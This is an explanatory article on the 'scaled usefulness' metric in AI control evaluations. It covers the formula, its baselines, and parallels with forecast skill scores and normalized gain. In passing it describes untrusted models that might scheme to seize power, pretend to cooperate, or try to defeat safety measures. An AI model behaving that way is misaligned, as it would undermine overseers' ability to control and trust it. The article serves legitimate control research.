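# Scaling usefulness between a trusted and an untrusted model in AI control evaluations

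## How the usefulness score is defined

Scaled usefulness is a score from AI control evaluations, which test whether people can safely get work out of an AI model that might be working against them. A score of 0 is the usefulness of a weaker model that its operators have good reason to trust, working alone, and a score of 1 is that of the stronger, untrusted model working with no safety measures. A system that scores 0.80 keeps four fifths of the difference in usefulness between the two.

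AI control is a fairly young line of AI safety research. Much of the older work is on alignment, which tries to give models the right goals. Control research starts from the case where alignment has failed. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to guard against its own AI agents, and describes control as a second layer of defense that limits the damage if alignment fails. Phuong, Jenner and colleagues judge that current models are neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned, and the plan is for later models that might be.

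### Trusted and untrusted models

The operator in a control evaluation has two AI models. The trusted model is weaker, and the operator judges it very unlikely to work against them. The untrusted model is stronger but might work against them.

Shlegeris (2023), in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, explained why the weaker model is the trusted one. Nobody had a reliable way to examine a capable model and establish that it was not just pretending to cooperate. Evaluators could, however, test whether a model had the strategic thinking and knowledge of its own situation that it would need to pretend, for example with a quiz on how a deceptive model should behave. A model that does badly on such tests is too incompetent to deceive the operator, so the operator can trust it. A model that does well may be well-meaning, but the operator cannot tell, so capable models are classed as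 untrusted.

Later definitions keep the same idea. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* uses "untrusted" only for models that might be scheming, which means choosing their actions to eventually seize power. The essay argues that, without a research breakthrough, we can confidently rule out scheming only when a model lacks the ability to do it. Phuong and colleagues likewise treat every AI model below a certain level of capability as trusted.

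"Untrusted" therefore describes the operator's evidence about a model, not the model's character. Shlegeris said explicitly, in answer to a reader's question, that a model can be aligned and still untrusted. Which models count as trusted is less settled. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* concedes that deciding this is methodologically messy, and doubts that the concept is robust enough to rely on once control really matters.

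### Why safety cannot be the only target

If only safety mattered, the operator could simply never use the strong model. Since that policy is already safe, Griffin, Thomson and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Games for AI Control* that evaluators must also measure usefulness. A Redwood Research essay argues more broadly that people who plan for dangerous AI have to accept some risk somewhere, "or else there's no planning to do". Many people who worry about AI prefer a stricter rule, under which nobody builds or deploys a very capable model that is plausibly misaligned. The essay replies on political grounds that companies are more likely to adopt control because it requires less of them.

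Once the operator uses the strong model, the safety measures interfere with some of its honest work. Phuong and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and the speed of a company's developers, and they expect it to get worse because more capable models call for more expensive measures. An evaluation that reported only safety would leave out how much work the operator had given up for it.

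Evaluators measure safety and usefulness under opposite assumptions about the untrusted model. For safety, as Griffin and colleagues explain, they assume that the model knows the safety measures and is trying to defeat them. For usefulness, they assume that the same model is honest and does its tasks. A usefulness score is therefore an estimate of how much work the operator gets if the model turns out to be honest. Whether that model should set the top of the scale is a separate question.

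### The formula

The score comes from three success rates measured on the same test. A success rate is the share of tasks that a model or system completes correctly.

- T is the success rate of the trusted model alone.
- N is the success rate of the untrusted model with no safety measures.
- S is the success rate of the supervised system, which is the untrusted model running under safety measures, whatever those are.

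The gap is the difference between the two models, N − T. Scaled usefulness is the share of that gap that the supervised system keeps:

U = (S − T) / (N − T)

AI control researchers often write T and U for the trusted and untrusted models themselves, but here every letter stands for a number.

Suppose a test has 200 tasks. The trusted model alone solves 60 of them, so T = 30%. The untrusted model solves 140 without safety measures, so N = 70%, and 124 with them, so S = 62%. Without safety measures, the untrusted model beats the trusted model by 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points, or 80 tasks. With them, its lead falls to 62 − 30 = 32 points, or 64 tasks. Dividing 32 by 40 gives U = 0.80. The score is 0.20 below 1 because the safety measures reduce the untrusted model's 80-task lead by 16 tasks.

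Rearranging the formula gives the plain success rate, S = T + U × (N − T), which here is 30 + 0.80 × 40 = 62. A supervised system with U = 0.80 solves as many tasks as an operator would on average by giving each task to the strong model with a probability of 80 percent and to the weak model otherwise, regardless of the task. The strong model would contribute 0.80 × 70 = 56 points and the weak model 0.20 × 30 = 6, which again makes 62.

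Other values of S, with the two ends held where they are, show how the scale behaves.

| Tasks solved out of 200 | S | U | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 24% | −0.15 | fewer correct results than the trusted model alone |
| 60 | 30% | 0 | level with the trusted model |
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 | half of the gap kept |
| 124 | 62% | 0.80 | the running example |
| 140 | 70% | 1 | level with the untrusted model without safety measures |
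| 148 | 74% | 1.10 | more correct results than the untrusted model without safety measures |

Scores can fall below 0 or above 1 because these values are reference points, not limits. A score below 0 means that the operator would have got more correct results with the strong model switched off. A score above 1 means that the strong model did better with the safety measures than without them, at least on this run of the test. In the running example, a system that failed every task would score −0.75, and one that solved every task would score 1.75. The formula requires N to be larger than T, since it would divide by zero if the two models did equally well.

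Only correct results enter the formula. Money, waiting time, human labor and any kinds of task that the test leaves out do not.

### Published versions

According to Griffin and colleagues, the original control evaluation, which Greenblatt and colleagues published in 2023, took the trusted model's ability as a baseline and normalized usefulness to between 0 and 1. In their own mathematical model, Griffin and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the trusted model can't solve any of the test problems and counting usefulness as the proportion of submitted solutions that came from the untrusted model. As the random mixture above shows, if the choice of model doesn't depend on how hard a problem is, the share of work that goes to the untrusted model equals, on average, the share of the gap that the system keeps, whatever the trusted model can do. The two shares can differ if the untrusted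 model gets mostly the easy problems or mostly the hard ones.

A 2025 evaluation scaled usefulness so that the trusted model scored 0 percent and the untrusted model, acting honestly, scored 100 percent. In the talk *Ctrl-Z*, Bhatt (2025) gave the raw success rates behind those endpoints. On 257 system administration tasks, the trusted model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved none, and the untrusted model, GPT-4o mini, solved 56 percent. Because the trusted model's rate, T, is zero, the subtractions drop out and the score is the system's raw success rate divided by 0.56. A supervised system that solved 28 percent of the tasks would score 0.50.

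One usefulness score in the talk was about 101 percent, or slightly above 1. Bhatt attributed this to noise in a small sample. That is plausible because 56 percent of 257 tasks is about 144, so one hundredth of the scale is between one and two tasks.

*Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (Pramod, Khoriaty and colleagues, 2026) also rescales usefulness so that the trusted model alone scores 0 and the untrusted model alone scores 1. On the main set of system administration tasks, the trusted model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had a raw rate of 47.3 percent, and the untrusted model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 70.6 percent. On a smaller held-out set, the rates were 45.5 and 68.5 percent, so the gap was almost the same, at 23 points. Both models' rates are above zero, so the calculation needs the full formula. These rates differ slightly from those in the running example because each task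 has several automatic checks and the raw rate is the average fraction passed, so a half-finished task earns partial credit. The formula works equally well with these averages. A supervised system that passed 65 percent of the checks on the main set would score (65 − 47.3) / 23.3, or about 0.76.

In tests like these, evaluators assign the roles of "trusted" and "untrusted", and a model can be given the untrusted role without anyone believing it is actually hostile. Pramod and colleagues say they chose their two models for their difference in capability and the cost of running them.

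### Why evaluators scale

Reporting S, either alone or as a percentage of N, gives credit for performance achieved without the strong model. In the running example, that percentage is 62 / 70, or 89 percent. But an operator who never uses the strong model would still score 30 / 70, or 43 percent, and 67 percent with the raw rates from Pramod and colleagues. This trivially safe policy is the reason a usefulness measure is needed, and it scores exactly 0 on the scaled measure.

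The subtraction also fits the operator's decision about whether to use the untrusted model. The trusted model is available anyway, and it solves 60 tasks without the risk that the untrusted model brings. By taking that risk, the operator gains at most 80 more correct results, or 64 with the safety measures on. However, the score subtracts the 60 as a total, not task by task. A supervised system may fail some tasks that the trusted model would have solved and make up for them on others, and U will not show this.

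Scaling matters most when the weak model performs well. In the 2025 evaluation, the weak model solved nothing (T = 0), so U equaled the simple percentage S / N. As T rises toward N, S / N increasingly overstates usefulness compared with U.

Evaluators also scale usefulness to put tests of different difficulty on one axis. The table shows the running example between an easier and a harder test, both invented for the comparison.

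| Test | T | N | S | S as a share of N | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 60% | 90% | 84% | 93% | 0.80 |
| Running example | 30% | 70% | 62% | 89% | 0.80 |
| Harder | 5% | 25% | 21% | 84% | 0.80 |

The unscaled success rates range from 21 to 84 percent, mostly because the tasks differ. Safety measures reduce success by 6, 8 and 4 percentage points in the three cases. In each case, though, the supervised system keeps four fifths of the untrusted model's gain over the trusted model, so the usefulness scores are the same.

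Suppose that a safety measure lowers the strong model's raw rate by five percentage points on each of two published task sets. On the 2025 tasks, where the gap between the models is 56 points, the score falls by about 0.09. On the main set that Pramod and colleagues used, where the gap is 23.3 points, it falls by about 0.21, because the same loss is more than twice as large a share of the strong model's advantage. Whether equal shares of unequal gaps are worth the same to an operator is a separate question, which people in other fields have also faced with the same formula.

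## What a share of a gap can and cannot say

### The same formula in other fields

Scaled usefulness is a recent use of an old calculation. Take a result, subtract a low reference point, and divide by the distance from that low point to a high one:

share = (result − low end) / (high end − low end)

For U, the result is S, the low end is T and the high end is N. The Celsius scale works the same way, with melting ice at the low end and boiling water at the high end.

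Weather forecasters call their version the skill score. A reference forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1 (Australian Water Information Dictionary, *skill score*). The reference is often climatology, a forecast that uses only past weather. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, lists the UK Met Office among the bodies that use skill scores as headline measures, and traces the idea to the 1980s.

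In physics teaching, the formula is called normalized gain. A class takes the same test of basic concepts before and after a course, and researchers divide the improvement by the largest improvement the class could have made. Hake (2002), in *Assessment of Student Learning in Introductory Science Courses*, gives the example of a class whose average rises from 44 to 63 percent. The class gained 19 of a possible 56 points, a normalized gain of 0.34. Hake popularized the measure in 1998, but it had already appeared as an "effectiveness index" in 1949 and a "gap closing parameter" in 1972.

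AI researchers use the formula too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested how well a strong model learns from a weak teacher. They trained a strong model on a weak model's imperfect answers and compared it with the same strong model trained on correct answers. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is 0 if the student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as the model trained on correct answers. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered half of the gap. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula. Performance gap recovered is the measure most similar to U, because a weak model and a strong model set its two ends.

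Some AI evaluators put a human achievement at the top. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect published Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a test in which AI agents look for ways to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726. It had saved 564 of the 690 steps between the starting recipe and the record, or 81.7 percent. (Fewer steps are better here, so both subtractions come out negative and the signs cancel.)

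| Measure | Formula | What scores 0 | What scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill score | (forecast − reference) / (perfect − reference) | a reference forecast | a perfect forecast |
| Normalized gain | (after − before) / (100 − before) | the class's own result before the course | full marks |
| Performance gap recovered | (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak) | the weak teacher | the strong model trained on correct answers |
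| Share of the human record gap | (agent − baseline) / (record − baseline) | the starting recipe | the best human result |
| Scaled usefulness, U | (S − T) / (N − T) | the trusted model alone | the untrusted model without safety measures |

The top of the first two scales is perfection, which is fixed, while the top of the other three is an actual result that a better model or a new record would change.

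### Comparisons that survive scaling

On one set of tasks with one pair of models, T and N are fixed. Scaling then only shifts and stretches the success rates, so the order of the systems can't change. If one supervised system solves 62 percent of the tasks and another solves 54 percent, the first also has the higher U.

The U scale also preserves the ratios of the distances between systems. If a third system solves 50 percent, the first system is 8 points ahead of the second, and the second is 4 points ahead of the third. On the U scale these leads become 0.20 and 0.10, so the first lead is still twice the second. Burns and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they report that, with their smallest teacher and largest student, changing the training method raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The teacher and the ceiling are the same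 in both cases.

A system with U = 0.80 leads the trusted model by twice as much as a system with U = 0.40, but it does not solve twice as many tasks, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. In the running example, the leads would be 32 and 16 points, and the success rates would be 62 and 46 percent.

These ratios also depend heavily on the baseline that counts as zero. The public leaderboard accepted Prime Intellect's starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 under the company's own stricter check, and the company used that number. A baseline of 3,250 would leave the agents in the same order and barely change Fable 5's share, from 81.7 to 80.6 percent, but it would cut the share of Kimi K2.7, the weakest agent to set any record, from 7.2 to 1.5 percent. Fable 5 would then have closed 52 times as much of the gap as Kimi K2.7, instead of 11 times as much.

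### What scaling removes

The score does not reflect the size of the gap between the two models. On a test of 200 tasks, U = 0.80 means 64 more correct results than the trusted model gets if the gap is 80 tasks, as in the running example, but only 8 more if the gap is 10 tasks.

A higher score can therefore come with a smaller benefit. Suppose one operator has a gap of 40 points and a U of 0.80, and another has a gap of 10 points and a U of 0.90. The first operator gets 32 more correct results per 100 tasks by using the untrusted model, and the second gets 9. The first operator has the better case for accepting the untrusted model's risk, despite the lower score.

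If two models perform equally well, there is no gap to take a share of. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with open models, all of its models were almost perfect on four of the 25 datasets, so it called those four uninformative and left them out of its other results.

A correction for the size of the gap that works on one kind of task can't be assumed to work on another, so it may not make scores from different tests comparable. In weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues found that the share recovered rose with the size of the student on language tasks but fell with it on chess puzzles. When the task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the share was usually around 10 percent and almost never above 20, even when the two models were fairly close. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image recognition test the share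 fell steadily as the gap between the models widened. These results are about training, so they don't show how U itself would move, but they suggest that the effect of a wider gap can change direction between kinds of task.

This limits comparisons between published control scores. The 2025 evaluation that Bhatt described and the one by Pramod and colleagues differ in their models, their tasks and the size of the usefulness gap between the trusted and untrusted models. A score of 0.80 in the first and 0.75 in the second would not mean that the first set of safety measures was less of a burden.

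### Does the plain difference keep more?

Wheatcroft would rather have forecasters report plain differences than skill scores, because a perfect forecast is often unattainable, the division introduces a statistical bias, and the scaled form discards useful information. Only the third objection matters for comparing scores.

Wheatcroft's clearest case is the ignorance score, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. A forecast that gave the outcome a probability of 1/4 scores 2 bits, one that gave it 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one that gave it 1 scores 0. An improvement of one bit always means the forecast gave the outcome twice as much probability.

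Expressed as a skill score, a forecaster's improvement from 2 bits to 1 is (1 − 2) / (0 − 2) = 0.5. Another forecaster starts at 4 bits, a probability of 1/16, and improves to 2 bits, or 1/4. The skill score is again 0.5, although the first forecaster doubled the probability on the outcome and the second quadrupled it. A reader can work out those factors from the plain differences, 1 bit and 2 bits, but not from the skill scores.

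Wheatcroft makes an exception for simple distances. If the average error of a forecast falls from 4 units to 3, the skill score is 0.25, which is easy to read as a 25 percent cut in the average error. If the *squared* error falls from 4 to 3, the skill score is also 0.25, but it is much harder to say what has improved by a quarter.

U is closer to the exception. When tasks are pass or fail, success rates count solved tasks, and a share of a count is easy to understand. The supervised system in the running example keeps 64 of the 80 extra tasks. Pramod and colleagues give partial credit, which makes the share harder to interpret, because one point of improvement could come from finishing a few more tasks or from getting slightly further on many. The raw average already has this ambiguity, and scaling doesn't add to it.

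The objection that a share hides the size of a lead applies fully here. A lead of 32 points means 32 more correct results per 100 tasks, which an operator can plan around, but nobody can recover the 32 points from U = 0.80 without knowing the gap. Evaluators can easily fix this by reporting T and N alongside U, which lets readers calculate both S and the plain difference.

The plain difference is also not enough by itself. S − T = 32 is four fifths of the untrusted model's advantage if N is 70 percent, but only about half of it if N is 92 percent. In the second case the safety measures lower the success rate by 30 points, which an operator could not tell from the difference alone, the measure Wheatcroft prefers. U does not show how large the gap between the two models is. An evaluation that reports all three success rates avoids both problems.

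### The dispute over normalized gain

Physics education researchers have argued for two decades about whether the scaled form makes different classes comparable. Hake's case for it rested on a survey of 62 courses with 6,542 students. Raw improvement correlated at −0.49 with the starting score, as expected, since classes that start high have less room to rise. For normalized gain, the correlation was +0.02. If the measure doesn't depend on where a class starts, a teacher at a selective university and a teacher at a high school can compare their methods. Normalized gain also differed greatly between methods, averaging 0.48 in courses with active participation and 0.23 in courses built on lectures.

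In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, however, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) later found a correlation of 0.43 between normalized gain and the class's starting average across 89 courses in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Cohen's d, which divides the improvement by the spread of the students' scores, had a weak correlation of −0.11 with the starting average, which could easily have been chance. They concluded that normalized gain is biased in favor of groups that start with higher scores.

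They then compared men's and women's gains in 43 courses. Men started with higher average scores in 41 of them. Men benefited more in 33 courses by normalized gain, but in 22 by Cohen's d. So a researcher's choice of denominator could decide whether a course seemed to widen the gap between men and women.

Coletta and Steinert replied in 2020 that normalized gain was a sound measure and that the analysis had left out students' reasoning skills. Students with stronger reasoning skills tend to start with higher scores and also to learn more from the same course, so a correlation between starting score and gain would reflect a real difference in learning. Coletta and Steinert examined five examples, including one that Nissen and colleagues had cited, and found no bias from the starting score once they analyzed the data carefully. They advised keeping normalized gain but reading it together with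 a measure of students' ability, such as SAT scores.

Measurement error probably doesn't explain the positive correlation. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) points out that random error in the starting score always pushes the correlation downward, because a class that was lucky on the first test looks as if it started higher and improved less. The wider literature hasn't settled whether the correlation exists. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016) reports that a later analysis of many published studies found no correlation with starting scores, just as Hake had.

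In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because neither would compare two courses on normalized gain alone when the students differ. Cohen's d has the same problem. Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond normalized gain*, followed one university's mechanics course over nine years. Better-prepared students tended to take it in spring, and both measures varied with the season. They proposed publishing the whole curve of final scores against starting scores, so that other teachers could look up how students like their own had done.

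For U, the safety measures correspond to the teaching method, and the tasks and the two models correspond to the students. A high score may mean that the safety measures are light, or that almost any safety measures would have been light on those tasks, for example because the tasks were short and rarely triggered an intervention. Coletta and Steinert's objection therefore applies fully here, and an evaluator has to hold the tasks and models fixed, or account for their differences, before crediting the safety measures. Hake had 62 courses on which to check whether the score depended on the starting point, but an evaluator can't do that check with two control evaluations that use different models and tasks.

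### Is every point of the gap worth the same?

The formula gives every percentage point of S equal weight. In the running example, raising S from 30 to 38 percent adds 0.20 to U, and so does raising it from 62 to 70 percent. Nissen and colleagues raise the same issue about normalized gain, which assumes that each point on the test represents the same amount of understanding.

U also doesn't depend on which tasks supply the points. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* (Zu, 2026) describes two classes with the same normalized gain. In one, students at every starting level contribute about equally. In the other, most of the gain comes from students who started low, while those who started high improve less or even decline. Similarly, the 16 tasks lost to the safety measures in the running example could be a random sample of the work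 or the 16 most valuable tasks.

Some evaluators have given up equal weights on purpose. In September 2026 the company Bespoke Labs released Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark of 29 machine learning research problems on which AI agents work for 24 hours. For measures with a known best value, such as accuracy, it scores progress on a logarithmic scale:

u = log(d₀ / d) / log(d₀ / d_ref)

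Here d₀ is the distance from the baseline to the best possible score, d is the agent's remaining distance to that score, and d_ref is the remaining distance for a strong reference solution. On this scale, halving an agent's error rate counts the same whether it falls from 40 percent to 20 or from 10 to 5. Bespoke Labs chose this scale on the grounds that progress is usually harder near the best possible score.

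The formula fits the running example if the trusted model is the baseline, the untrusted model is the reference solution and 100 percent is the best possible score. Then u, like U, is 0 at T and 1 at N. The last column of the table instead shows the share of the gap in completed jobs, assuming that the operator's work comes in jobs of three tasks, that one failed task ruins the whole job and that failures are independent.

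| Success rate | U | Logarithmic share, u | Share in jobs of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 38% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 62% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the logarithmic scale, the last 8 points are worth about twice as much as the first 8. When a job consists of three tasks, they are worth almost four times as much. The operator then loses a third of the untrusted model's advantage to the safety measures, instead of a fifth.

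Bespoke Labs then converts u into u / (1 + u) when the baseline earns nothing, which keeps rewards below 1 and gives the reference solution a reward of 0.5. This second step favors early progress, and in the running example it more than offsets the first step, which favors late progress. The first 8 points would earn 0.13 and the last 8 would earn 0.08. So even within one benchmark, whether late progress counts for more depends on the range of scores.

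There is decent evidence that late progress is harder. In Prime Intellect's test, Fable 5 cut 280 steps in its first 24 hours, then needed most of another eight days to cut 284 more. That difficulty is a reason to reward late progress more in a test of research ability, but it doesn't matter to an operator who uses the untrusted model for separate tasks of similar value. Equal weights are right for that operator, but wrong for one whose tasks depend on one another, as in the jobs made up of three tasks.

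The systems rank in the same order in every column of the table, so a ranking by U doesn't depend on this choice, but the ratios between systems do. A system that solves 62 percent of the tasks keeps 1.6 times as much of the gap as one that solves 50 percent if each task counts equally, and 2.2 times as much if the work comes in groups of three tasks.

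## What 0 and 1 stand for

T and N depend on how many attempts, which tools and how much time the evaluator gives each model. The evaluator could also pick something other than a model for the lower end of the scale. Each of these choices moves an end of the scale, which changes U even if the supervised system solves exactly the same tasks.

### Three candidates for zero

Control evaluations usually set zero at the usefulness of the trusted model alone. This suits an operator who already uses the trusted model and is deciding whether to add the untrusted one.

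A stricter zero is the usefulness of the trusted model when it has more attempts or better tools. Strong models tend to cost more to run than weak ones, and safety measures add to that cost, so the operator could spend the same money on improving the trusted model's results. An operator with a fixed budget needs this comparison, because under the usual zero, some of the results credited to the untrusted model might also have come from a few more tries by the trusted model.

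The third candidate for zero is using no AI, which suits a company or regulator deciding whether AI should do the work. If nobody would do the tasks without AI, zero is a success rate of 0 percent, and U becomes the unscaled share S / N. If employees would do them, zero is their unaided success rate, which may be higher than T because a weak model can be less useful than no model.

The table applies these zeros to the running example, with N = 70% and S = 62%. The 45% and 55% rates are invented.

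| What scores 0 | Success rate at 0 | U |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, and nobody does the tasks | 0% | 0.89 |
| The trusted model alone | 30% | 0.80 |
| The trusted model with more attempts | 45% | 0.68 |
| No AI, and employees do the tasks | 55% | 0.47 |

The supervised system solves the same 124 tasks in every row.

### Reference forecasts

Weather forecasters face this choice when they pick a reference for the skill score. They can use chance, climatology, or persistence (the forecast that tomorrow will be like today). Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, found persistence a harder test than a random forecast. She argued for it partly because numerical weather models need a lot of computing, so forecasters should be able to show that the models improve on a forecast that needs almost none. Mittermaier acknowledged that the same forecasts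 can look worse against the harder reference.

A short calculation shows by how much. Write each day's temperature as a departure from the seasonal average, choose units in which these departures have a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between one day and the next. The mean squared errors of four simple forecasts are then:

- a randomly chosen past day: 2
- the seasonal average (climatology): 1
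- today's departure again (persistence): 2(1 − r)
- r times today's departure, a blend of the last two: 1 − r²

Persistence beats chance whenever r is above 0, and beats climatology when r is above 0.5. The blend is never worse than persistence or climatology. Suppose r is 0.6 and a weather model has a squared error of 0.32. A perfect forecast has an error of 0, so the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the reference's error.

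| Reference forecast | Its squared error | Skill score of the weather model |
|---|---|---|
| Random past day | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| Climatology | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Persistence | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Blend | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, described general agreement that the most accurate naive method should be the reference. By that rule, the reference should be the linear combination of climatology and persistence. Meteorologists had known for some 30 years that the combination is more accurate than either method alone, and Murphy was surprised at how little this had changed their practice. Adopting it would lower many scores for operational forecasts.

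The argument for the strictest reference is that a weaker one gives forecasters credit for something anyone could do. In a control evaluation, the counterpart of a naive forecast is whatever the operator can get without the untrusted model, so by the same argument the zero should be the best system the operator could build from trusted models at a similar cost. But persistence takes one line to define and every forecaster who computes it gets the same answer, whereas the best trusted system depends on how hard the evaluator tries to build it. A weak attempt sets the zero too low and makes U too high. The trusted model alone is therefore the more practical zero for comparing published evaluations, provided the evaluators describe its setup, but the stricter zero is better for an operator's own decision.

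### How far the trusted model can go

Extra attempts can substantially improve a weak model's results. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), repeated attempts raised an open model's success rate on a set of software repair tasks from 15.9 to 56 percent. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. But the 56 percent includes every task with at least one correct attempt, and an operator would still have to find that attempt.

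Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) included that step in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. They gave OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano eight attempts at each of 500 software repair tasks. AI judges then rejected weak candidates and compared the rest in pairs, without seeing the tests that decide whether a repair works. One attempt solved 67.0 percent of the tasks, and eight attempts with selection solved 76.4 percent. Perfect selection would have solved 79.0 percent. The published result for a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, was also 76.4 percent. Both cost about a dollar per task, although Sunkaraneni and colleagues caution that the settings behind the two costs differ.

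Suppose an operator trusts GPT-5.4 nano but not Claude Opus 4.5. With one attempt for nano, the gap between the models is 9.4 points and U is defined. With eight attempts and selection, there is no gap, so U is undefined and the operator has no reason to accept the risk of using Opus on these tasks. A better untrusted model would restore the gap. If it solved 87 percent of the tasks without safety measures and 83 percent with them, U would be 0.80 relative to nano's single attempt and 0.62 relative to its eight attempts with selection.

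Selecting among repeated attempts has limits. Going from eight attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks with at least one correct repair only from 79.0 to 79.2 percent. On a set of hard formal proofs, selection raised the success rate from 19.5 to 25.0 percent, an improvement small enough that it could have been chance. A perfect judge would have reached 32.3 percent. In some cases a poor judge made the results worse than a single attempt. An evaluator therefore has to measure this stricter zero on the tasks in question. The judges would also have to be trusted models, since using the untrusted model to select would reintroduce its risk.

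Better tools seem to matter less, at least on programming tasks. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory of the task and determines when it stops. On 50 tasks, changing the harness changed a model's success rate by 0 to 8 points, and most of these differences could have been due to chance. Even so, 8 points is as much as the safety measures take away in the running example.

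### Is the untrusted model a maximum?

Burns and colleagues meant the top of their scale to represent "everything the strong model knows". In control evaluations, N similarly represents the amount of work the operator could get by ignoring the risk. But N is measured in one setup, and the same model would often do better in another.

The most important setting is probably the budget, which evaluators usually cap in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested recent models under a range of caps. Raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25 percent. On one cybersecurity exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI concludes that if a model's success rate is still rising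 when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound.

AISI's earlier study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. A curve like this has no obvious point to use as the maximum.

A larger budget does not always raise a model's score. On a test of medical questions, the score of every model AISI ran leveled off within its usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a set of security tasks. AISI suggests that extra budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Control evaluations often use such tasks, so a tight budget cap is more likely to lower N in them.

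The number of tasks a model solves also depends on attempts, feedback and the harness. In *AgencyBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 28.1 percent of the tasks at the first attempt and 53.1 percent when it could try again after feedback from a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 21.9 to 40.6 percent. Vats and Golev cite a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 52.1 percent of the tasks in one harness and 57.8 percent in another.

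The answer format that evaluators ask for can change the scores that both 0 and 1 stand for. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weak-to-strong experiment on school math problems, run first with step-by-step reasoning and then with direct answers. With reasoning, the weak model scored 74.8 percent and the ceiling was 80.4 percent, a gap of less than 6 points. With direct answers, they scored 14.6 and 30.9 percent, a gap of 16 points. The student recovered 7 percent of the gap with reasoning and −6 percent with direct answers.

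In the running example, suppose a larger budget would raise N from 70 to 78 percent. If the evaluator gives the larger budget only to the unsupervised model, U falls from 0.80 to 32 / 48, or 0.67. If the supervised system gets the same budget and also gains 8 points, U rises to 40 / 48, or 0.83. The safety measures are the same in both cases. The evaluator needs to measure N and S with the same budget, which should be the one the operator would actually use.

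### Scores above 1

N is not a maximum, so a supervised system can beat it, and in weak-to-strong training some clearly have. With the best version of their method, Shi and colleagues recovered 120.5 percent of the gap on the school math problems and 121.3 percent on harder ones. With another pair of models, they recovered 126.8 percent on the harder problems. There the weak model solved 11.4 percent, the ceiling was 19.6 percent and the student solved 21.8 percent, so the student's lead of 2.2 points over the ceiling was more than a quarter of the 8.2-point gap between the weak model and the ceiling.

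Part of the excess came from the small size of the test. Shi and colleagues scored 13 versions of their method on 500 problems and then on 5,000. Seven versions beat the ceiling on the small test, and three still beat it on the large one, where the 126.8 percent fell to 107.2 percent. The ceiling comes from only one way of training, which uses the correct answers, and a better choice of training material can exceed it.

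A more recent training method, from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), beat its ceiling by an average of 0.11 points on the kind of data the student had trained on. On other kinds of data, it fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on correct labels for that data. Whether a student exceeds the ceiling can therefore depend on which data the evaluator tests it on.

Weak models also answer some questions correctly that strong models get wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports average scores over 180 training runs of 79.2 percent for the weak teacher, 82.5 percent for the student and 86.3 percent for the usual ceiling model. The student therefore recovered 46 percent of the gap between the teacher and that ceiling. Adding the teacher's correct answers wherever the ceiling model was wrong would raise the ceiling to 89.2 percent, and the student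 recovered only 33 percent of that larger gap. The student correctly answered 42 percent of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, so some of the teacher's extra knowledge was passed on.

The same could happen in control. If the two models in the running example succeeded independently of each other, both could solve 21 percent of the tasks, and at least one could solve 30 + 70 − 21 = 79 percent. A supervised system that always used the right model would then score (79 − 30) / 40, or about 1.2. Independence is probably too generous an assumption, because strong models can usually do most of what weak ones can. But it isn't absurd, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test.

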